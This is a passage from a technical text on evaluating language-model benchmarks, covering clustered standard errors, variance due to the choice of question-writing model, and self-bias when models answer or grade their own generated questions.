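Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks that people wrote. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks each maths question in several languages. The effective sizes below follow from dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio:

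| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much information. If the clusters in each benchmark were the same size, these ratios would imply a within-cluster correlation ρ of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H.

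Templates can be much worse. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns grade-school maths questions into templates and produces many variants of each. A small maths model answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates. Qiu then drew 100 problems at a time, over and over, and changed only the number of templates they came from:

| Source of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of accuracy | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
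|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, so with ten templates it missed the target almost half the time. Across difficulty levels, ρ ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. These values are higher than a typical evaluation would give, because Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which removed most of the randomness in the answers and left the differences between templates.

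Shared origin sometimes matters less than this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found a median ρ of only 0.034 across 129 submitted systems. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories counted for only about as much as 26 tasks drawn at random. For most systems, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, so it depends on the tested model as well as the benchmark.

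*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers and air-handling units. A program, not a language model, expanded 118 rules written by engineers into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. If a rule applies when condition C holds together with either A or B, the program makes one scenario from A and C and another from B and C. It then repeats each scenario with different correct actions and wrong options.

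The clustering analysis covers 5,180 of these questions, about 45 per rule. De Silva and colleagues report a mean ρ of 0.896 and a design effect of about 40, so the 5,180 questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, the margin of error grows from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

These figures don't fit the paper's other results. At 75% accuracy, a ρ of 0.896 would mean a standard deviation of about 41 points in accuracy between rules, with nearly every rule close to 0% or 100%. The paper reports an average standard deviation of 22 points, and only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model are at exactly 0% or 100%. Its intervals with the rule as the unit average ±4.1 points, about 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones. That ratio implies a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample of about 500, which is still a loss of nine tenths of the sample. The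 published 0.896 is close to the reliability of a rule's average over 45 questions, which may be what the calculation measured.

The comparison of the top two models doesn't depend on which ρ is right. A paired test on questions gives p = 0.15, and the same test on rules gives p = 0.51. Neither is significant, but accounting for clustering turns a suggestive lead into one that chance could easily produce. Ignoring clustering can mislead, as the paper's ratings of models by pairwise wins show. The intervals for those ratings came from resampling questions, and an appendix concludes from them that the leader has a "statistically distinguishable advantage". The main text says that the ratings don't separate the models, because the resampling should have used rules.

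Very large clusters can greatly increase the variance even when ρ is tiny. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro by their 14 subjects, about 859 questions in each. At that size, a ρ of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance. Of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten, four had too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the observed size before the grouping was taken into account, and six did afterwards.

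### Choosing the clusters

MMLU-Pro's subjects should count as clusters if a new version of the test would draw other subjects from a longer list, because the differences between subjects would then be sampling error. If the new version would cover the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, those differences aren't sampling error.

Qiu shows on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, that the extra scatter depends on how the problems are drawn. When each draw took all the problems from 12 of the set's 35 combinations of subject and level, the usual formula predicted the extra scatter fairly well (3.14 times the baseline, against 2.87 measured). When the mix of subjects and levels stayed fixed, the extra scatter disappeared and ordinary confidence intervals covered the target 99% of the time. A high ρ therefore shows that a label is related to difficulty, but doesn't by itself show that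 the evaluator must correct for it.

The cluster should be the largest unit that the pipeline would sample afresh to make a new question set. If a pipeline samples documents, cuts them into chunks and writes three questions per chunk, the cluster is the document. If every document also goes through the same ten templates, questions can resemble each other because they share a document or because they share a template. The evaluator can then add the variance clustered by document to the variance clustered by template, and subtract the variance clustered by each combination of the two, which the sum has counted twice.

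Grouping the questions is easy if the pipeline stores the document, prompt, template and batch number with each one. But many published sets contain only the questions and answers, so the evaluator has to reconstruct the groups, for example by using text similarity. An embedding model turns each question and its answer into a single list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. The evaluator links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each linked group as a cluster.

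No similarity threshold is right for every set of questions. A strict threshold finds only paraphrases, while a loose one can link the whole set into a single group, because question 1 resembles question 2, which resembles question 3, and so on. It is safer to try several thresholds and report how the standard error changes. Comparing wording can also miss related questions. "In which year did the Suez Canal open?" looks more like "In which year did the Erie Canal open?" than like a question about Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had the Suez Canal built. Grouping questions by the names they mention would catch the connection between the Suez and de Lesseps questions.

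A simple check is to assign the questions at random to groups of the same sizes, recompute the clustered standard error, and repeat this many times. If the reconstructed groups give a clearly larger standard error than the random ones, they capture some real dependence between questions. If they don't, the questions may be independent, or the grouping may have missed whatever connects them.

### Too few clusters

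Clustered standard errors are estimates, and they tend to be too small when there are few clusters. A sample of ten documents may easily include no unusually hard ones, in which case the standard error won't reflect how much documents can differ. Economists often start to worry when there are fewer than 20 to 50 clusters.

Resampling whole templates works much better than resampling problems, but with ten templates its 95% intervals covered the target only 85% of the time, as the last column of the GSM-Symbolic table shows. On SWE-bench, coverage was 53% with 40 tasks from two repositories and zero with all 40 from one repository. The clustered formula fails in the same way, because with a single cluster the deviations from the overall accuracy add up to exactly zero, which makes the standard error zero.

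Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the t-distribution, which is 2.26 for ten clusters, partly corrects the problem. If earlier results exist, estimating ρ from them works better. Qiu estimated ρ on templates from 15 maths questions not used in the test, and multiplied the ordinary margin by the square root of the design effect. With ten templates, this raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured scatter of 9.2. Coverage returned to between 93% and 98% on the clustered GSM-Symbolic draws and to about 95% on SWE-bench, even with one repository.

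### Averages over several tested models

When a report averages ten models' scores on 3,000 questions, the 30,000 answers are not independent. The ten answers to each question form a cluster, because a hard question is usually hard for all the models. If r is the correlation between two models' scores on the same question, then M models and n questions give an effective sample of Mn / (1 + (M − 1)r), which never exceeds n/r. With r = 0.4 (an invented value), the 30,000 answers are equivalent to about 6,500 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise that number above 7,500. If the questions are also clustered by document, the effective sample is smaller still.

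*Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines which people language models name in their answers, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation (ρ) of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values built on 225 short scenarios, repeated runs of a model gave nearly the same answers. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. The same applies when a judge grades one answer repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

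The usual solution is to treat the question as the unit of analysis. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, collected 3,464 answers to 433 exam questions from four models in two languages, and computed their intervals by resampling whole questions. GPT-5's margin of error was about 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 if its 866 answers had been treated as independent.

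This correction applies to averages. When models are compared with one another, shared questions are an advantage, for the same reason that pairing works. *Who Gets Named* points out that applying the design effect to such a comparison would correct in the wrong direction.

### When new draws give the same score

Some generated benchmarks are more stable than this might suggest. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new facts overturn it. A program builds a network of rules about objects with made-up names, turns it into a conversation and works out the correct answer at every step. The researchers ran the program with 20 random seeds (numbers that determine its random choices) to get 20 sets of 30 conversations in each of two easy settings. For the eight models tested, the standard deviation of accuracy across the sets was between 2.4 and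 5.4 points, and no set was significantly easier or harder than the others.

The measured scatter is close to what independent questions would produce. If the redrawn conversations are as long as those in the main benchmark, each set has about 380 questions in one setting and 130 in the other. The scatter is then between 1.0 and 1.4 times what the ordinary formula predicts, so the design effect is at most about 2, even though several questions share each conversation. One possible reason is that the correct answer keeps changing as new facts arrive, which makes success at one step a weaker predictor of success at the next.

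Sadhu and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.949 as a sign of reproducibility. Its groups are the 16 combinations of model and setting, so it measures something different from ρ. A high value means that the combinations differ from each other far more than the 20 draws do. Average accuracy ranges from 47% to 93% across the combinations, so almost any test with moderate sampling error would produce a high value.

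Repeating an evaluation shows only the variation that comes from whatever is redrawn each time. Suppose 100 documents supply 30 questions each, accuracy is 50% and ρ is 0.2. If the evaluator regenerates all 3,000 questions from the same documents, the score will vary with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. With new documents each time, the standard deviation would be about 2.4 points. An evaluator who only regenerated questions from the same documents would therefore think the score about three times as precise as it is.

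In DERELAB, the program draws new networks and facts for each of the 20 sets but reuses the same sentence templates and kinds of rule, so any bias from these is the same in every set. A language model that writes each new set from new documents also stays the same from set to set. All the questions it writes for a set form one cluster, the largest in the set, and because there is only one such cluster, its contribution to the standard error would be zero under the clustered formula.

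## How the choice of question-writer changes the score

An evaluator can treat question-writers like documents, by using several and counting each as one draw from all the models the evaluator might reasonably have asked to write the questions.

### A term that more questions cannot reduce

Suppose W question-writers produce n questions in total, in equal shares, and each writer works from its own documents, G in all. The variance of the average score is then

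Var = τ²/W + ρp(1 − p)/G + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/n

The between-writer variance, τ², measures how much the tested model's accuracy varies from writer to writer, excluding chance variation in the documents and questions each writer produced. The other two terms split the earlier clustered variance into a part for documents and a part for questions. The first term contains neither n nor G, so only adding more writers can reduce it.

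In an invented case, accuracy varies between writers with a standard deviation of 4 points. One writer produces 3,000 questions from 300 articles, ρ is 0.1, and the tested model scores 71%. In squared percentage points, the three terms are 16, 0.7 and 0.6. Together they give a standard error of 4.2 points and a margin of 8.2, and most of that comes from the writer. The next table keeps ten questions per article and changes only the size of the set:

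| Questions from one writer | Margin for this writer's questions | Margin for writers in general | How often the narrower interval contains the average over writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±7.1 points | ±10.6 points | 81% |
| 3,000 | ±2.2 | ±8.2 | 41% |
| 30,000 | ±0.7 | ±7.9 | 14% |
| No limit | 0 | ±7.8 | 0% |

The last column gets worse as the set grows because the interval narrows around a value that is specific to one writer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern in simulations of other choices that evaluators make. Its variance formula divides the variance due to prompt wording by the number of prompts and the variance due to the judge by the number of judges. Intervals that omit these terms exclude the target value more often as the number of questions rises.

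The margin of 8 points assumes that the evaluator already knows the standard deviation of 4, which can't be estimated from one writer's results. If the evaluator uses five writers and their scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of their average is 4/√5, or 1.8 points. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, from the t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, because five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread (the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.4 to 11.5 points). The margin is therefore ±5.0 points. Ten writers would give ±2.9 and three would give ±9.9. Two would give ±36, so two writers can show that the choice of writer matters but are nearly useless for measuring how much.

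The spread of the five scores already includes random variation from each writer's own documents and questions, so the evaluator doesn't add those terms again. To estimate τ² separately, the evaluator subtracts the variance they contribute. If each writer produced 600 questions from 60 articles, each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so τ² is about 16 − 6.5 = 9.5 and τ is about 3.1 points. If all five writers work from the same articles, an unusually hard selection lowers all five scores together. The spread between writers doesn't include this error, so the evaluator must add it.

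### How far question-writers differ

The cleanest test is to have two writers work from the same documents and instructions. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, took 100 of its source texts and had Claude Opus 5.5 write three questions about each, using the template that Alibaba's Qwen-Plus had followed for the original set. GPT-6-sol scored 89.0% on Qwen-Plus's 300 questions and 84.3% on Claude's. The 95% interval for the 4.7-point difference runs from −1.0 to 10.3, so the difference could be due to chance. With this much variation, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 300 source texts.

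Larger shifts occur in other kinds of test. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) examines whether judges can tell a correct answer from a flawed one. In 200 items, the researchers replaced flawed answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeping the questions and correct answers the same. All seven judges did worse on the new version, by an average of 17.8 points. An automatic check had rated the flaws in the two versions as almost equally subtle, so it did not measure whatever made Claude's harder to spot.

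*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of invented patient records, offers some evidence on the other side. When a second model rewrote the clinical notes while the correct answers stayed fixed, the ranking of the tested models barely changed. The paper also describes their absolute performance as essentially unchanged, which seems fair for most of the tasks, but on retrieval every model's score fell by 0.058 to 0.144. The second model controlled only the wording of the notes, whereas a model that writes whole questions also decides which facts to ask about, what counts as the answer, and which wrong options to offer.

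The widest comparison of question-writers is in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. Its authors, Majurski and Matuszek, took 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that already had human-written questions, and had 13 models write new questions about the passages. They then tested 13 models on both versions. For each writer they computed the correlation between accuracy on its questions and accuracy on the human ones, across all combinations of tested model and dataset. They also computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if both versions put the tested models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are some of the results:

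| Question-writer | Accuracy correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five writers pooled | 0.743 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.823 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.733 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.544 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Phi-4 | 0.349 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.276 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

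Nearly every model scored close to 100% on GPT-4.1 mini's questions, so the scores showed little difference between strong and weak models. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the questions were too long. They had asked the writers to include enough detail to make each question clear without its passage, and some writers included too much. For example, such a writer might ask in which year the Suez Canal opened in the presence of Empress Eugénie. Anyone who knows that she was the wife of Napoleon III can rule out 1914 and 1956, and a guess between the remaining two options is right half the time.

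The pooled set beat 12 of the 13 individual writers on accuracy correlation. Only Llama 4 Maverick did better, but an evaluator working on a new subject has no human-written questions to identify the best writer in advance. General ability is a poor guide. GPT-4.1 had an accuracy correlation of 0.578, lower than the 0.650 of Google's much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Pooling mainly protects against accidentally picking a bad writer.

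Writers also differ in what they ask about. *YourBench* (2025), an open-source system that generates evaluations from a user's documents, compared many models' questions on validity and diversity. Human annotators rated about 2,000 questions, and a question counted as valid if it was clear, sensible and answerable from its source. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 96% validity, but its questions were often routine and covered a narrow range. Qwen2.5 32B had one of the highest diversity scores and somewhat lower validity. The trade-off seems loose, since DeepSeek V3 did well on both. Filtering for validity still won't make two writers interchangeable, because two sets of entirely valid questions can test different parts of a document.

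### Generated questions compared with human ones

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested whether a model could recreate two reading tests that people had written. CondaQA is about the implications of negated statements, and DROP requires arithmetic or comparison over a passage. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the new versions, after the researchers had spent several rounds refining the prompts. They kept only questions that one of them judged valid and that at least two of three human annotators answered the same way, so wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain much of the result:

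| Tested model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The CondaQA figures are accuracies, and the DROP figures measure how many words of the answer match the key. The generated questions were easier for every model on both tests, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. Part of the DROP gap is probably because the people who wrote the original DROP questions had to find ones that an older reading model couldn't answer, and Gill and colleagues didn't impose this requirement on GPT-4-Turbo.

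Sixteen researchers and doctoral students compared the generated questions with the human ones, without being told which was which, and more often preferred the generated ones. Gill and colleagues think this is because generated questions are simpler and follow the instructions more closely. On CondaQA the human questions were both longer and harder, while Majurski and Matuszek found the opposite. Length alone doesn't determine difficulty, because extra words can either require more reasoning or give away the answer.

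Human difficulty labels don't reliably show how hard a question is for a model. NIST estimated the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond from the results of 22 language models and found only a weak relationship with the levels that the questions' human writers had assigned. An evaluator who asks two question-writers for "hard" questions therefore has little reason to expect the two sets to be equally hard for a model.

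### Whether preserved rankings are enough

Supporters of generated benchmarks reasonably reply that most users want to choose between models, so they need the ranking rather than the absolute scores. Generated questions rank models in the same order as human-written ones, so a set from one writer is good enough.

Several results support the second premise. *YourBench* recreated seven subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU from a few Wikipedia pages each, and the average scores of eight models kept their original order. The DROP columns above also have the same order in both versions, and Majurski and Matuszek got a rank correlation of 0.83 when they recreated six subjects of MMLU-Pro from textbooks.

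Changing the question-writer can also change how models rank. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last place on the human questions to first on the generated ones, and the rank correlation between the two versions is −0.3. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared language models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, and found that human and generated questions often ranked them differently, sometimes in nearly opposite orders. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) tested 12 models on benchmarks from four different writers, and no model ranked first on all four. The paper attributes this to the benchmarks' varying difficulty and content. If the differences in difficulty had affected all models equally, the same model would have ranked first each time.

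#### Few models

All of these results, favourable or not, come from tests of only a few models. With five models, only a perfect rank correlation is significant at the 5% level; even 0.9 is not. The failures on CondaQA and in the retrieval study involve five models at most, so they are weak evidence too. All five scores on the human version of CondaQA correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 116, which suggests that the set has about 116 questions and that each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could have caused some of the changes in ranking.

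For 13 models, an observed rank correlation of 0.91 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.97. Such correlations can change substantially as more models are added. In *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), a library cataloguing benchmark built from model-written documents, the rank correlation between two tasks was 0.45 for the first nine models to finish, which were mostly small and cheap, and 0.815 for all 24.

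#### Small gaps

Rank correlations are high when the tested models differ widely, because almost any sensible test will put them in the same order. The *YourBench* comparison includes Llama 2 7B from 2023, which came last by a wide margin in both versions. When scores on the generated questions are averaged over the seven subjects, the older Qwen 72B leads Qwen2.5 7B by only about 0.2 points, and Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 70B by about 0.4. The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about one point on each average. The perfect ordering was therefore partly luck, and a second set of questions from the same writers could easily have swapped either pair.

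Agreement was also weaker on single subjects. Across the 56 combinations of subject and model, accuracy on the original questions and accuracy on the generated ones had a correlation of only 0.38. The overall ranking is therefore less useful for choosing a model for a single subject, such as virology, than the perfect score suggests.

The variance formula shows how large a lead has to be. If a change of writer moves two models' scores with a correlation of r, and both models have the same τ, then the gap between them varies between writers with a standard deviation of

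τ_gap = τ × √(2(1 − r))

With the invented τ of 4 points and a high r of 0.9, this is 1.8 points. The gap measured on one writer's questions then has a margin of error of at least 3.5 points, however many questions there are. A model that leads by ten points would almost certainly still lead on a new writer's questions, but one that leads by two might not. The reading tests fit this pattern. The five models' scores on the human questions spanned 24 points on DROP, where their ranking stayed the same, and only 11 on CondaQA, where it changed.

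#### Claims about the level

Even a perfectly preserved ranking doesn't show how much a model knows, because adding 20 points to every score changes neither the order nor the correlation. Bommarito found rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.77 between the generated documents and two real-world collections. But a simple word-counting classifier, trained and tested within each collection, scored 0.88 on the generated documents and only 0.51 and 0.56 on the real-world collections.

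Scores don't always shift in the same direction, so there is no standard correction. *YourBench* describes its questions as consistently harder than the originals, which is true of the averages. In social science, all eight models scored between 24 and 42 points lower on the generated version. If the pass mark were 60%, seven of them would pass the original test and none would pass the generated one. In virology, however, seven of the eight scored higher on the generated version.

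A claim that a model scores above chance is also a claim about the level of its score, so it can depend on who wrote the questions. A model that scores 71% on four-option questions is 46 points above chance, and no plausible difference between writers would overturn that. But suppose a model scores 30% on 3,000 questions from one writer. The margin for that writer's questions is a little over 2 points, so the model clearly beats chance on them. If scores this low also vary between writers with a standard deviation of 4 points, the interval for writers in general runs from about 22% to 38%, which includes the chance score of 25%. The result may then be due to this writer's habits, such as making the right option the longest, rather than to knowledge of the subject. An average of 30% over five writers would be only just significant.

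### Writers as a fixed choice

A critic may object that evaluators don't choose question-writers at random. An evaluator who picks GPT-5 because it is good at the job doesn't care how a worse model would have done. Messing takes this view of judges, treating prompts as a sample of possible wordings but models as fixed, because evaluators choose models deliberately.

The objection is sound. If the writer is fixed, τ²/W drops out of the formula and the narrow interval is correct, but only for questions from that writer. The evaluator can say that a model scores 71% ± 2.2 points on GPT-5's questions about canals from this prompt. They can also compare two models on those questions, or track one developer's models over several years, provided the writer, prompt and filter stay the same. They cannot present 71% as the model's accuracy on canal history, or compare it with a score from a benchmark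 that another model wrote.

Even if the evaluator carefully chose GPT-5 to write the questions, that choice is incidental for readers who want to know about canals and would accept questions from any competent writer.

The same results can support a claim about the writers used or a claim about writers like them, but with different margins of error. Suppose five writers produce 600 questions each, and the tested model averages 71% with a standard deviation of 4 points between writers. The margin is about ±2.2 points for the average over these five writers and ±5.0 for writers like them. Messing reports a similar difference for judges. In simulations where the target was a fixed panel, intervals that allow for new judges contained the target 99% to 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. If only 20 models are good enough to write the questions, five of them are a quarter of the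 population, and the ±5.0 shrinks to about ±4.3.

NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, but an evaluator still has to decide whether another writer's questions count as similar to those in the benchmark. NIST recommends a type of regression, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates each tested model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It typically gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do, though it requires more assumptions. An evaluator could add a term for the question-writer, but estimating it would require questions from more than one writer.

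Treating the writers as a sample can miss errors they share. Developers train language models on much the same text and in similar ways, so the writers may all choose the same famous facts or make their questions too easy. Five writers could then produce scores that are within a point of one another but all wrong in the same direction. Neither the t-interval nor τ would show this error, because both depend only on how much the scores differ between writers.

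Bommarito's collection offers weak evidence of this. Its documents came from 25 models, although one wrote nearly half, and they were still much easier to classify than those in either real collection. The exact name of the subject class appeared in the first 200 words of 19% of the generated documents, compared with 6% of passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of digitised books. Deleting such giveaway words lowered the average score by 3.4 points on the generated documents and 1.2 on the Gutenberg ones, so they explain only a small part of the gap. The rest may come from the kind of text as much as from who wrote it. To find a bias that all the writers share, an evaluator needs some questions from outside the group, such as a few hundred written by people who know the subject.

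## Bias when a model answers its own questions

A model that answers questions it wrote may have an advantage that no other model shares. Its raw score can't show this, because easy questions raise every model's score. Self-bias is the systematic gain or loss a model shows on its own questions relative to other models. In this invented example, models A and B answer questions from three writers:

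| Question-writer | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| B | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| C | 72% | 68% | 4 |

Suppose C's questions favour neither model, so that A's true lead is 4 points. A leads by 8 points on its own questions and by zero on B's, so each model gains 4 points from being the writer. B's scores alone don't show this gain, because B's questions are harder and B scores lower on them than on A's. The gain shows only in the comparison with A, whose score falls further on B's questions than B's does.

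Self-bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If it raises a model's score from 67% to 71%, the typical total error, √(bias² + SE²), falls only from 4.8 points at 300 independent questions to 4.1 at 3,000, and it can never fall below 4.

### Seven models on their own tests

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write their own versions of two human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. The writers included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each produced 50 questions per sub-task (algebra, for example). All seven models then took all the tests. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each score by an average:

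relative performance = model's score / average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative performance on its own questions − relative performance on the human-written questions

The mean self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These are differences between ratios, so subtracting 10.3 points from a model's accuracy would be wrong. A self-bias of 0.103 means that a model's lead over the reference models is about 6 points larger on its own questions if the reference models average 60%, and about 9 points larger if they average 90%.

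The ratio can be misleading for a single model. Suppose a strong model scores 80% on the human-written test, where the average is 60%, and 95% on an easy generated test, where the average is 90%. Its relative performance drops from 1.33 to 1.06, which gives a self-bias of −0.28 even if the generated questions are fair to every model.

The mean over all seven models is more trustworthy. In this experiment the seven writers were also the reference models, so their relative performances on any one test must average exactly 1. The human-written scores therefore cancel out of the mean, and 0.103 is how far above the group's average a model typically scored on its own test. Some models had probably seen the human-written tests in training, and a statistical check for such leaks flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Leaks can't explain the 0.103, though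 they can explain why some models did relatively badly on almost every generated test.

### Where the advantage comes from

Yuan and colleagues measured three possible causes separately:

| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Human questions, with keys from the model | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | The model's questions, with new wording and new keys | 0.025 | 0.008 |
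| Style | Human questions in the model's wording, with human keys | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Total self-bias | The model's questions and keys | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Errors in an answer key favor the model that wrote it, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If a model records 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened, it is likely to give the same answer when tested, while a model that correctly answers 1869 loses the point.

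Yuan and colleagues also prove that self-written keys raise accuracy on average. Suppose two models each pick 1869 with a probability of 60%, and otherwise the first picks 1859 and the second 1914. Each agrees with a key from its own earlier attempt 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) but with the other's key only 36% of the time (0.6²). In general, the average advantage for two models is half the sum of the squared differences between their answer probabilities, so it is never negative. An individual model can still score lower with its own key than with another model's. Either model in this example would agree 60% of the time with a key from a model that always picks 1869.

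Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong answer keys. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three causes, which is larger than the total self-bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics). They may also overstate the role of wrong keys in an ordinary generated set, because the measurement uses human exam questions, and a model may well write worse keys for those than for questions it made up itself.

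The figure for question domain has a different weakness because it relies on OpenAI's o3-mini. Ideally, people would reword and answer the model's questions, but that was impractical at this scale, so o3-mini did both. The figure therefore measures an advantage on questions with o3-mini's wording and answer keys, and a model that makes the same errors as o3-mini will appear to benefit from its choice of subject.

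### More questions or more writers

Yuan and colleagues then combined questions from several writers into one test. When they increased its size from 50 to 200 questions per sub-task, self-bias in a plain mixture stayed at 0.021. When they kept the size fixed and increased the number of writers from three to seven, it fell from 0.031 to 0.008. The last column of this table isn't from the paper:

| Writers | Self-bias, plain mixture | Self-bias, weighted mixture | Calculated from dilution |
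|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The calculation assumes that mixing does nothing to the questions themselves. If a writer gains g on its own questions, then in an equal mixture of T writers it gains g/T overall. The other writers gain as much, which raises the average used for comparison. In these later experiments the researchers drew the reference models at random from a pool of 16, and T gains of g/T raise the pool's average by g/16. A writer's self-bias in the mixture is therefore

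g × (1/T − 1/16)

For a single writer in mathematics, the published value after some repairs to the questions is 0.100, which makes g about 0.107. The calculated column uses that value and matches the measured column to within 0.002.

By the same formula, a model in the pool that wrote none of the questions gains nothing, so it falls behind an equally capable model that wrote some by g/T. With seven writers that is 0.015, or about 0.9 points when the average score is 60%. A plain mixture can therefore be fair among its writers and still favour all of them over a model that wrote no questions.

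### Each model ranks itself first

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found self-bias strong enough to change the winner. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Each model wrote 200 texts per language, all three translated them, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. These are the average ranks, where lower is better:

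| Translator | Gemini wrote and graded | GPT-4.1 wrote and graded | Claude wrote and graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it, so a negative value means the model favours itself. Self-bias was −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55 for Claude.

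To separate writing from grading, the researchers replaced the models' grades with those of MetricX-QE, a program that scores translations. Self-bias shrank to −0.12, −0.24 and −0.09. Most of Claude's advantage thus came from Claude's grading, while most of GPT-4.1's came from its texts. (Google, which develops Gemini, also built MetricX-QE, so the program isn't wholly independent of the tested models.)

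Gemini showed almost no self-bias on Kurdish (0.005), the one exception among the twelve combinations of model and language. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because Kurdish has more training text than the other three languages, which lets a model write more varied texts with fewer patterns peculiar to that model. But GPT-4.1 and Claude still showed self-bias on Kurdish.

The paper's broader explanation is that a model with a poor command of a language uses repetitive phrases, which it then translates better than its rivals do. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts contained long runs of repetition. When MetricX-QE did the grading, the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts produced less self-bias than the 50 least varied. When the models also did the grading, choosing varied texts didn't significantly reduce GPT-4.1's self-bias. Repetition also can't explain why Claude had the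 largest self-bias of the three models, since Claude produced no long runs of repetition.

If the explanation is right, a model writing canal questions in English should show little self-bias. In the reverse direction, from English into Bemba or Aymara, every model's self-bias was between −0.15 and 0.15. On open-ended chat prompts, Gemini's self-bias was −0.02 in English and −0.39 in Bemba. Xu and colleagues describe self-bias on English and Korean prompts as near zero, but in their table GPT-4.1's is −0.21 in both languages, about the same as its −0.22 in Bemba.

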